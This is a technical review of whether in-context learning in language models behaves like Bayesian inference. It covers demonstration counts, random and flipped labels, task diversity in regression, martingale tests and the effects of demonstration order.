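| Placement | Paired with the task in pretraining | Never paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once | "Classify ticket priority" | "revert" for "reply" |
| Repeated in every demonstration | The field "task: sentiment" | A private label such as "operation: Atlas" |
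| Different in each demonstration | Paraphrases such as "sentiment" and "tone" | A different private label each time |

The seventh format is a familiar template in which some demonstrations contain typing errors.

For familiar instructions, the theorem requires a positive KL divergence between any two tasks and log-likelihood ratios that are integrable (finite in average size). Once n is large enough, the error is at most βe^(−αn) plus the model's approximation error, where β includes the effects of the prior and any shared instruction. The theorem doesn't require a minimum token probability or a threshold of 86.6 nats, but it also doesn't specify how large n must be, so it can't be used to calculate the number of demonstrations needed.

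The integrability condition can fail in the paper's own basic set-up, where each output is an exact function of the input and a single demonstration can eliminate a rival, but the conclusion still holds there. The condition is better suited to noisy labels, like those in the paper's modular-arithmetic test. The evidence in that test was 5.41λ nats per demonstration, where λ is the share of identifying demonstrations.

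Copying one instruction into every demonstration adds no evidence about the task beyond the first copy, since the writer chose the wording only once. Independently chosen paraphrases each add evidence if the tasks favour different wordings. If each paraphrase added 0.1 nats on average, the number of demonstrations needed in the film-review example, starting from even odds, would fall from 12.5 to about 10.

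An instruction that was never paired with the intended task has probability zero under that task, so ordinary updating would rule the task out. The paper avoids this by giving the instruction a finite effect, using a method described below. If an unfamiliar instruction shifts the log odds towards a rival task by B nats and the prompt uses it throughout, overcoming the shift takes about B/κ extra demonstrations, but the exponential rate stays the same. In the modular-arithmetic test, a shift of 5 nats would require about one extra demonstration if all demonstrations were identifying, and about four if only a quarter were.

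When instructions differ between demonstrations, each one can shift the log odds towards the rival task, so evidence for the correct task must accumulate faster than these shifts. Suppose that a typing error in the film-review example shifts the log odds towards the rival by 1 nat. If a fifth of the demonstrations contain an error, the net evidence falls from 0.368 to 0.168 nats per demonstration, and the average number of demonstrations required rises from 12.5 to 27. If more than 37 per cent contain one, additional demonstrations favour the rival.

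### What the continuation assumption leaves open

To give an unfamiliar instruction a finite effect, the paper represents instructions as lists of token vectors and draws a straight line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. It assumes that the log-likelihood ratio between tasks extends along this line as an analytic function, meaning one that a power series describes near every point, and stays finite at the unfamiliar instruction.

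Pretraining does not determine the value at that end. Real instructions are isolated points in the space of token vectors, and infinitely many analytic functions agree at those points and differ elsewhere. Knowing a function's values along a stretch of the line, however short, would determine it everywhere, but pretraining does not provide that. Two models could therefore fit the pretraining text equally well and respond quite differently to the same unfamiliar label. The paper acknowledges this and presents its result as conditional on one chosen extension, which a transformer with smooth components can supply.

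The theorem also does not limit the size of the shift, so B could be 5 nats or 500. Its exponential bound applies to the extended Bayesian predictor. An actual model's error includes an additional term for its difference from that predictor, and this term may depend on the number of demonstrations. The model approaches the right answer only if this term shrinks as well.

The assumption would be unnecessary if the intended task produced the instruction with even a tiny probability, because ordinary Bayesian updating would then apply. At a probability of one in a million, the shift would be at most 13.8 nats, or about 38 film-review demonstrations. But according to the paper, a model may not learn such a rare pairing from a finite amount of text, so the instruction could still be unfamiliar in practice.

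## Tasks absent from pretraining and wrong labels

The theorems of Xie and colleagues and of Wies and colleagues assume that the task behind the demonstrations is one of the mixture's components. If it is not, its prior is zero, and so is its posterior, however many demonstrations follow. The posterior still has to settle somewhere. If the demonstrations are independent draws from a distribution P outside the mixture, each one changes the log odds of component θ₁ against component θ₂ by an average of

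$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \theta_2) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \theta_1).$$

The posterior therefore concentrates on the component with the smallest KL divergence from P. Further demonstrations increase that component's posterior weight, even if its answers are wrong.

Wrong labels are a mild case of this problem because the inputs, label set and format are all familiar, and only the pairing of inputs with labels is unfamiliar.

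### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in prompts of 16 demonstrations with labels drawn at random. They tested models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label from the input. Several of the models were near chance on many datasets even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much.

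Wies and colleagues cite this result as support for their theory. Their Lemma 1 allows random labels because its separation condition already ensures that the inputs supply nearly all the evidence. Stanford AI Lab gives a looser version of the argument, in which random labels remove one source of evidence but leave the inputs, the label set and the format.

But random labels are also evidence for any rival task whose labels are random. In the film-review example, a label that disagrees with its review counts against the sentiment task by more than an agreeing label counts for it. If half of 16 labels agree, the prompt is about 3,500 times (8.2 nats) more likely under the coin-flip task than under the sentiment task. A Bayes-optimal predictor would then keep labelling by sentiment only if coin-flip labels were at least 3,500 times rarer than sentiment labels in pretraining. They may well be,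 since few people label reviews at random. But with 32 demonstrations, half of them agreeing, the factor rises to about 12.6 million, so the theory predicts that random labels do more harm in longer prompts.

The evidence for that prediction is weak. Min and colleagues tested models below 13 billion parameters and found a gap of 0.8 to 1.6 points between accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with random labels at nearly every prompt length they tried. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of up to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, and the gap widened with larger models and more demonstrations, but only because accuracy with correct labels rose. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat, whereas it should fall towards chance according to the calculation.

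In their test with arbitrary symbols as labels, they reassigned the symbols for each prompt so that no fixed mapping could help. Small models barely improved with more demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 matched their accuracy with correct, natural labels. Much smaller models were capable of task recognition. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3, at 350 million parameters, already beat guessing by about 10 points.

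### Flipped labels

Flipping every label is a harder test than using arbitrary symbols, because the demonstrations contradict what the labels normally mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) did this with 16 demonstrations per class on six two-class datasets. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score well below 50 per cent. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance.

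A hypothetical mixture of three tasks shows how a Bayes-optimal predictor could produce both patterns. The sentiment task has a prior of 0.9, the coin-flip task has a prior of 0.099, and an inverted task, whose labels disagree with the reviews 90% of the time, has a prior of 0.001. In this example, every label in the prompt contradicts its review.

| Flipped demonstrations | Posterior of sentiment | Posterior of coin flips | Posterior of inverted | Probability of the usual label |
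|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

If the mixture has no inverted task, the last column stops at 0.5, because the coin-flip task is then the closest component. Accuracy near chance can therefore mean either that the model has no inverted task or that the prompt was too short for the model to identify it.

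That ambiguity affects *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with at most eight demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4 per cent on the film reviews of SST-2 when the labels were flipped and 92.5 per cent when they were correct. Averaged over eight datasets, the scores were 52.8 per cent with flipped labels and 79.3 per cent with correct ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the meanings of labels, and stresses that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies show that this model lost its usual mapping on film reviews without adopting the new one. The prompt also told the model to classify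 the sentiment, which favours the usual mapping.

The effect of a low prior should fade as prompts get longer, because overcoming it takes a fixed amount of evidence. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared default and flipped labels at the largest number of demonstrations tested for each model and task, and performance was still usually significantly worse with flipped labels. Either those models gave the flipped tasks almost no prior probability, or they did not accumulate the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

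Model size does not decide whether a model can learn wrong labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned classification tasks with flipped labels, including Mamba2-1.3B and Zamba2-1.2B, which rely wholly or partly on a recurrent state instead of attention. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* reports a related test on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The demonstrations had "×" between two numbers but gave their sum. As the prompt grew from 1 to 50 demonstrations, the probabilities of the correct digits changed less with each new demonstration, which suggests that the model settled on addition. When the wrong operator varied between demonstrations, the probabilities kept fluctuating.

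In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, removing the attention heads for recognition made recognition collapse, while removing the separate heads for learning mainly lowered accuracy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Bayes' rule has no such competition, because it multiplies the evidence from the inputs, the label set and the pairing into a single posterior.

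### Regression tasks outside the training set

Nobody can be sure that a task is absent from web text. Raventós, Paul and colleagues avoided this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) by constructing the training mixture themselves. Each task was a list **w** of eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each demonstration paired a random input **x** with the output **w**·**x** plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25. They fixed M such tasks, trained a transformer on prompts of up to 16 demonstrations from them, and tested it on new coefficients from the same normal distribution.

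They compared the network with two predictors. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training mixture averages the M stored lists, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{w}_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)^2\right)}.$$

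If any coefficients are possible, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, which estimates them from the prompt alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}.$$

On a new task, the stored-list predictor converges to the stored list nearest the new coefficients. Even with 32,768 lists in eight dimensions, the squared distance to the nearest one is typically about 0.8, so a squared error of about 0.8 beyond the noise remains however long the prompt is. Ridge regression reduces this error to below 0.3 after 16 demonstrations and keeps improving.

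With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the stored-list predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to beat that predictor on new tasks, and at 32,768 it performed as well as ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training on more prompts from the same tasks. The extra data moved the network towards the stored-list predictor below roughly 2¹⁴ tasks and towards ridge regression above 2¹⁵, even though the stored-list predictor has a lower training loss.

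This conflicts with Wies and colleagues' assumption that enough pretraining examples bring the model arbitrarily close to the mixture. In these runs, more examples of the same tasks took the network further from the mixture, and it did better on new tasks when it was further away. A much longer run might reverse the trend, but quadrupling the training of a smaller network did not move its threshold.

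Imprecise memory of its training tasks does not alone explain the transformer's performance. Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored list into a small normal distribution, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than the resulting predictor. It also scaled much better with dimension. Its threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. For the stored-list predictor, halving the remaining error on a new task takes about 16 times as many tasks in 8 dimensions and 65,536 times as many in 32.

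They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, which is true relative to the M training tasks. But ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for a normal prior over all coefficients, so one could also say that the network inferred the population from which its tasks came. The mixture theory still holds on that reading, but the number of demonstrations then depends on the prior the network has learned, which we can't determine by counting tasks in the training data.

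The switch happens because storing tasks helps less and takes more storage as the number of tasks, M, grows. Over a 16-demonstration prompt, a predictor that infers the coefficients from a normal prior loses about 15.4 nats compared with one that is given them. A predictor with the stored list of tasks loses at most ln M nats. The list therefore saves at least 11 nats when M is 64 and 5 nats when M is 32,768, while the number of coefficients to store rises from 512 to 262,144.

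Storage capacity does seem to matter. By the usual count for this architecture, the main network had about 1.6 million weights in its layers. The smaller network had an eighth as many, and its threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, was also about an eighth as high. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold, and penalizing large weights lowered it, so capacity is only part of the explanation.

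The switch also occurs in other set-ups. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for linear regression and for drawing balls from urns. Gibson and colleagues found it for Markov chains. They varied the number of chains from 8 to 1,024, and throughout training their network stayed close to one of four predictors. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues defined diversity by something other than the number of distinct tasks. They also found a switch, from a solution that works only within the training distribution to one that covers the whole task space, and mapped how the two kinds of diversity interact. These results are consistent with the failure of GINC's models, which were trained on only five tasks, to learn new ones.

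### New tasks from familiar parts

Stanford AI Lab's blog post offers another reply to the zero-prior problem. It mentions an experiment by Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals, vegetables as sports, and so on. No such task is likely to occur in web text, but text does contain categories, and it contains permuting and swapping. If a latent task is a combination of parts, with a prior that multiplies across them,

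$$p(\theta) = p(\text{part}_1)\,p(\text{part}_2)\cdots p(\text{part}_J),$$

then a combination that never occurred in pretraining still has a positive prior.

Suppose there are 100 relations and 100 formats, all equally common, and that pretraining contains 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs. The product prior gives each missing pair a probability of 1 in 10,000. Overcoming that prior takes 9.2 nats of evidence, or about 25 demonstrations at the rate of the film-review example. But the Bayes-optimal predictor for the actual training text gives the missing pairs zero probability, since they never occur. The reply therefore holds only if the network generalises beyond its training mixture, as the regression networks did above their threshold, and does so by recombining familiar relations and formats.

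*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* takes a different route, in which the posterior never has to select the new task. A plan splits the task into K familiar subtasks, and the demonstrations show every intermediate state. At each step the model receives a new prompt containing only the examples for that step. The error on the whole task is then at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k n} + \varepsilon_k\right],$$

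where αₖ is the rate at which demonstrations identify subtask k, βₖ collects the effects of its prior and instruction, and εₖ is the model's own error on that step.

For a fixed total error, ten equally difficult steps need (ln 10)/α more demonstrations than one step. If each demonstration provides as much evidence as in the film-review example, α is 0.184 and the increase is about 12.5 demonstrations. The model's own errors are a bigger concern, because they add up across steps and more demonstrations are not guaranteed to reduce them. If the model's error is 1 per cent per step, the total over ten steps can reach 10 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the plan is already known, and finding it may be the main difficulty.

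The accompanying experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B on seven-digit addition. One plan used operations the researchers had trained the model on, including six-digit addition. Another plan required intermediate seven-digit additions, which they had not trained it on, and did worse than answering directly. This illustrates how one unreliable step can spoil a plan, but the experiment doesn't test how the error falls with the number of demonstrations.

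The evidence on whether models combine parts without a plan is discouraging. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on nine composite tasks. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "give the opposites" and a hash sign after them means "swap the order", so "* Eager Proud #" should give "Humble Listless". The prompt mixed examples of each operation with examples of the combination.

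More examples of the combination improved accuracy, but more examples of the single operations usually reduced it. Increasing the single-operation examples from 2 to 30 per operation lowered Llama-13B's average accuracy by 7.5 per cent. Accuracy fell because the models increasingly performed the first operation alone on the composite question as examples of that operation accumulated. A predictor with a product prior would have used those examples to learn what the asterisk means. These models behaved more as if each operation were a complete task competing with the combination. Adding intermediate results to the composite examples did not reliably help, but accuracy improved when Liu, Xu and colleagues rewrote the single-operation examples as composite ones with marked gaps for the missing steps.

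### Which parts models recover

Liu, Wan and Liu also scored each part of the rules their models stated. The models had predicted yes-or-no labels well above chance but seldom stated the correct rule. A rule consisted of the relevant attributes, the permitted levels of each (low, medium or high), and how many of these conditions had to hold (all, at least one, or at least m). No model named exactly the right set of attributes. Permitted levels were right for 38 to 71 per cent of the correctly named attributes when all conditions had to hold, and for 5 to 24 per cent when one was enough. The threshold m was right at most 3 per cent of the time. Applying the stated rules to new inputs gave an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.63, below that of the models' direct answers.

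When the researchers then named the relevant attributes, recovery rose to between 19 and 84 per cent for the "all" rules but stayed at zero for the others. Revealing both attributes and levels brought recovery to between 81 and 100 per cent for the "all" and "at least one" rules. For these rules, the model only has to copy the answer, because the prompt already states how the conditions combine and the attributes and levels supply the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' claim that complementary parts support recovery. The "at least m" rules are more informative because the model still has to infer m. Two of the four models found it at least 94 per cent of the time, one found it 47 per cent of the time, and one never did.

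### Whether parts still give a count

A mixture over parts gives a count of demonstrations if someone specifies the parts. For example, there are 103,872 "all" rules with up to four relevant attributes out of eight, each permitting one or two of its three levels. If these rules are equally likely, the uncertainty is 11.6 nats. A yes-or-no label supplies at most 0.69 nats, so identifying the rule from the labels takes at least 17 demonstrations. Choosing the inputs to balance the two labels, as Liu, Wan and Liu did, can make the inputs informative too and lower that minimum.

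Ruling out the most similar rule usually takes more demonstrations. Two four-attribute rules that differ in one permitted level of one attribute disagree only on inputs that have this level and satisfy the other three conditions. If those conditions each permit two levels, the rules disagree on 8 of the 81 inputs, and 45 uniformly drawn demonstrations have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If those conditions each permit one level, the rules disagree on only 1 input, and the same chance requires 371 demonstrations. Predicting well takes fewer demonstrations, since confusing the two rules causes errors only on the inputs where they disagree.

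The prompts in Liu, Wan and Liu were consistent with only one rule in the class, so the models' errors contradict the count for that class. The models' learned prior may cover far more rules than these, which would reconcile the errors with the theory, but the same explanation could be given for any failure. The count is therefore testable only if the experimenter fixes the parts and their prior beforehand.

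After Liu, Wan and Liu fine-tuned their smaller model only on "at least m" rules, it recovered 94 per cent of "all" rules and 98 per cent of "at least one" rules from demonstrations. The transfer is smaller than it looks, because "all" and "at least one" are the two extreme cases of "at least m". Still, the result shows that the failure of models without this training is not a fixed limit on what a transformer can infer from a prompt.

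Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, relate the number of demonstrations needed to the structure of the family of tasks. Their tasks were quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the full family and another on a hidden two-dimensional part of it, then tested both on new functions from that part. After four demonstrations, the squared error was 0.67 for the transformer trained on the full family and 0.08 for the other. Ridge regression on all 21 coefficients had an error of 0.17 after 16 demonstrations and needed 20 to get a lower error than the second transformer had after four.

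Knowing the family therefore saved about 16 demonstrations on functions that the network had never seen. The paper's theorem is much less precise than this comparison. Given enough pretraining tasks, it bounds the error by a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many demonstrations. Exact inference would need fewer demonstrations still, because the outputs have no noise and two demonstrations generally determine a function in a known two-dimensional family.

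## Whether trained models weigh demonstrations as the theory says

The demonstration counts so far apply to a Bayes-optimal predictor, which a trained network only approximates. The network may therefore answer badly even when the prompt contains enough demonstrations to identify the task.

### Accuracy after every possible prompt

Wies and colleagues deal with this difference through their premise that enough pretraining data make every next-token probability accurate to within η. With p for the mixture's probability and f for the network's, this means

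$$\max_{o_1,\ldots,o_T}\left|\,p(o_T \mid o_1 \ldots o_{T-1}) - f(o_T \mid o_1 \ldots o_{T-1})\,\right| < \eta.$$

The maximum is over all sequences of any length, including prompts absent from the training text and sequences longer than the network can read. Wies and colleagues adopt the premise to avoid complications they consider unnecessary for their question, which is how models learn from prompts that do not resemble pretraining text. But the premise already assumes that the model is accurate on such prompts.

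The training loss gives little reason to expect trained models to weigh demonstrations as the theory says, because it weights each context by how often the context occurs. Suppose that one token in a million of the pretraining text follows something like a list of demonstrations. By Pinsker's inequality, the network's probabilities after such lists are guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the mixture's if its loss there is at most 0.02 nats per token above the best possible value. The average loss over all text guarantees this only if it is within 0.00000002 nats of its own best possible value. A network with a higher average loss may still handle the lists well, but only if what it learned from common contexts carries over to rare ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

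### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

A theory can instead bound the network's average error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression tasks of several types, such as linear and curved functions. Each prompt comes from drawing a type, then a function f of that type, then independent inputs with noisy outputs. For a predictor M, they split the average squared error into two parts:

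$$\mathbb{E}\,(f - M)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{prompt})}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

The identity follows from adding and subtracting M_Bayes inside the square. The cross term averages to zero because M_Bayes is the mean of f given the prompt. Better pretraining can shrink only the Bayes gap, because the posterior variance depends only on the tasks and the number of demonstrations.

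**The Bayes gap.** The bound covers a simplified transformer that converts each demonstration into m features and averages them with equal weights, so the order of the demonstrations has no effect. With N pretraining prompts of p demonstrations each, the expected gap is at most of order

$$m^{-2s/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input features plus one, and s, at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction varies with the prompt. More features make the approximation finer but need more data. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink as (pN)^(−2s/(d+2s)). For eight input features and s = 1, halving them takes about 45 times as much pretraining data. The last term falls only with N, because a longer prompt provides more data about one function but no new functions.

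The smoothness condition is doubtful for mixtures. It requires that changing one of k demonstrations by a small amount ε changes the Bayes-optimal prediction by at most Lε^s/k, for a constant L. Suppose there are two types, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives −1, with equal priors and noise of variance 1. The Bayes-optimal prediction is then tanh(Σyᵢ). If the outputs sum to zero, raising one by 0.1 raises the prediction by about 0.1, however many demonstrations there are. L must therefore be at least as large as k. If L grows with the length of the prompt, the bound no longer depends on p in the stated way.

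**The posterior variance.** After k demonstrations, this part is at most the error of the best method that knows the true type (measured on the hardest function of that type), plus

$$5B^2\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right].$$

B is the largest possible value of |f|, π is the prior of the true type, and T is the number of types. D is the smallest average log-likelihood advantage per demonstration that the true type has over any other type. C also depends on how much that advantage varies. The result requires every new demonstration to favour the true type on average, whatever came before. A single point on a graph may not meet this requirement, since a line and a curve can fit it equally well. The result does not require a token probability floor or a minimum separation of many nats.

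Wakayama and Suzuki say that only a few demonstrations are needed to identify the type. Their bound falls exponentially, but the rate can be slow. With log-likelihood ratios like those in the film-review example, the first exponential falls to 0.01 after 25 demonstrations, while the second takes about 330 if Hoeffding's inequality is used to measure variation. In the long run, the error in learning the function within its type falls even more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations for linear regression.

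Wakayama and Suzuki also trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions, for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal predictions. The gap between the networks' predictions and the optimal ones shrank as they increased the number of pretraining prompts, N (500 to 2,000), or the prompts' length, p (5 to 15). A curve in both pN and N explained 91 per cent of the variation, against 3 per cent for a curve in N alone and 2 per cent for one in p alone. The comparison supports the view that both quantities matter, but it does not establish that they act through their product, since each rival curve left one of them out. With enough pretraining, the network's error closely followed the Bayes-optimal predictor's, and after a few demonstrations it approached that of a predictor given the function's type.

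These networks were trained on prompts made of demonstrations, as the theorem assumes. Another theorem allows the inputs to follow a different distribution at test time, and bounds the change in the Bayes gap by a multiple of the distance between the two prompt distributions. Neither result covers a model trained on web text and then prompted with a list of demonstrations, which is the case where Wies and colleagues needed their premise.

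### Martingale tests

For a large language model, nobody knows the pretraining mixture, so nobody can compute its Bayes gap. Researchers can still check properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. If demonstrations are independent given the task, the predictor must treat them as exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same demonstrations has the same probability. Exchangeability in turn implies the martingale property:

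$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_1 \ldots z_n) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_1 \ldots z_n) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation equals the forecast for any later one. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after two heads is 3/4. If the predictor simulates another flip, that probability becomes 4/5 after heads and 3/5 after tails. The average is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4. Simulated data contain no new information, so they cannot change the forecast on average.

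Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a series of observations and let them generate many continuations. They measured whether the average value drifted along a continuation and how strongly successive values were correlated, then compared both statistics with the range that a reference Bayesian model produced. The choice of prior mattered little at these sample sizes, since replacing a uniform prior with a heavily skewed one changed the range by only about 0.0001. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

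- **Coin flips.** After 50 flips, most models stayed within the range for continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. For continuations of 100 flips, more of them fell outside it.
- **Normally distributed numbers.** After 100 numbers with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property.
- **Symptoms and diseases.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read short statements about 80 patients, and both deviated.

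Falck and colleagues also measured how fast uncertainty shrank as the number of coin flips in the prompt grew. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data by these models. They are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian prediction, because errors accumulate when a model reads its own output. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long continuation. A 1 per cent chance per step becomes 22 per cent over 25 flips and 63 per cent over 100. This accumulation matters less in ordinary use, where a person supplies the demonstrations and the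 model produces only the next answer.

A violation is also compatible with the mixture that Xie and colleagues proposed. Their tasks are hidden Markov models, in which order matters, so a Bayes-optimal predictor for that mixture need not treat a list of coin flips as exchangeable. Web text contains lists that end, change subject or start to alternate, and a good predictor of web text should expect this. Passing the test would also have established little, because a model that gave heads a probability of 0.5 after any sequence would satisfy the martingale property without learning anything from its prompt.

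Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly in one prompt and recorded its exact probability for each option. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn separately from the model removed most of the drift. Coin flips showed the reverse pattern, in which short continuations mostly passed and long ones failed. A likely reason is that the coin-flip prompts already held 50 observations, whereas these began with none. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Because the answers added no outside evidence, the experiment tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, not how it weighs demonstrations.

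### The cost of order sensitivity

Exchangeability also implies that reordering demonstrations leaves the prediction unchanged, and language models violate this too. In Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, the reply to the martingale tests is to measure how much a violation costs. The measure is log loss, whose expected excess over the Bayesian predictor's equals the KL divergence between their predictions, added up along the sequence. If b is the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when it reads the demonstrations in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over orders, then

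$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J.$$

J is the cost of relying on one arbitrary order, and it is zero if order has no effect.

Log loss can penalize a model only slightly for depending on the order of the demonstrations. Suppose the Bayesian probability of a label is 0.5, and a model gives 0.4 with one order and 0.6 with another. The average equals the Bayesian probability, and J is only 0.02 nats. But if there are two labels, the model's top answer changes with the order, and the theorems of Xie and colleagues and of Wies and colleagues are about the top answer.

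Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of random symbols. After 256 coin flips, the divergence from the Bayesian prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion one (a bit is 0.69 nats). These divergences are small, but the later flips also improve the prediction only slightly. By a rough calculation, a predictor that used only about 30 of the 256 flips, chosen at random, would be as far from the Bayesian prediction as the smaller model, and one that used about 50 would be as far from it as the larger model. When the researchers averaged each model's predictions over different orders of the flips, the divergences fell to 0.002 and 0.001 bits, so most of the Bayes gap in this test came from order.

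The position signals that a transformer adds to its input explain much of the effect of demonstration order. Restarting the position numbers at each demonstration, without changing the weights, cut the variance between orders about 21-fold in Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised the loss by 0.020 nats, so the model was better calibrated to the positions it had trained with. Small transformers trained from scratch without position signals gave the same prediction for every order, to within rounding, but they also pooled their inputs in a way that ignores order. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which is a second source of order effects.

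On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Chlon and colleagues tried 16 random orders of eight demonstrations for each of 1,200 questions. The probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between orders. Averaging the predictions across orders changed accuracy from 69.9 to 70.1 per cent, within the margin of error. Of the 359 questions the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order. The effect is far smaller than the swings of 10 to 40 per cent on GINC. But an exam question with its answer options already makes the task clear, so the demonstrations add little information about it in any order.

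Order mattered more when the prompt contained 3 to 60 passages of evidence for a factual question. J was 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.002 per question on MMLU. Both models date from 2024, and J differed tenfold between them, so extrapolating to newer models is risky.

How one classifies order effects depends on what one thinks the theory describes. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, keeps the assumption of exchangeable data and treats order effects as departures of the trained network from the ideal predictor, which places them in the Bayes gap. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a practical approach, encouraging predictions that do not depend on order and filtering out generated data on which the model does not behave like a Bayesian predictor.

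### Coin flips and forgetting

Coin flips also allow a direct comparison of a model's prediction with the posterior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open models, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning changed little when told the coin's bias and kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent. Example flips worked better. Three reduced the error considerably, but 100 did not eliminate it. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

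Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation to poor priors rather than faulty updating, but their own measurements suggest that the updating also departs from Bayes' rule. They showed models 50 flips of a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads, then 50 flips of one with a 25 per cent chance, and fitted an update rule that multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1, and lower values discount older evidence. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

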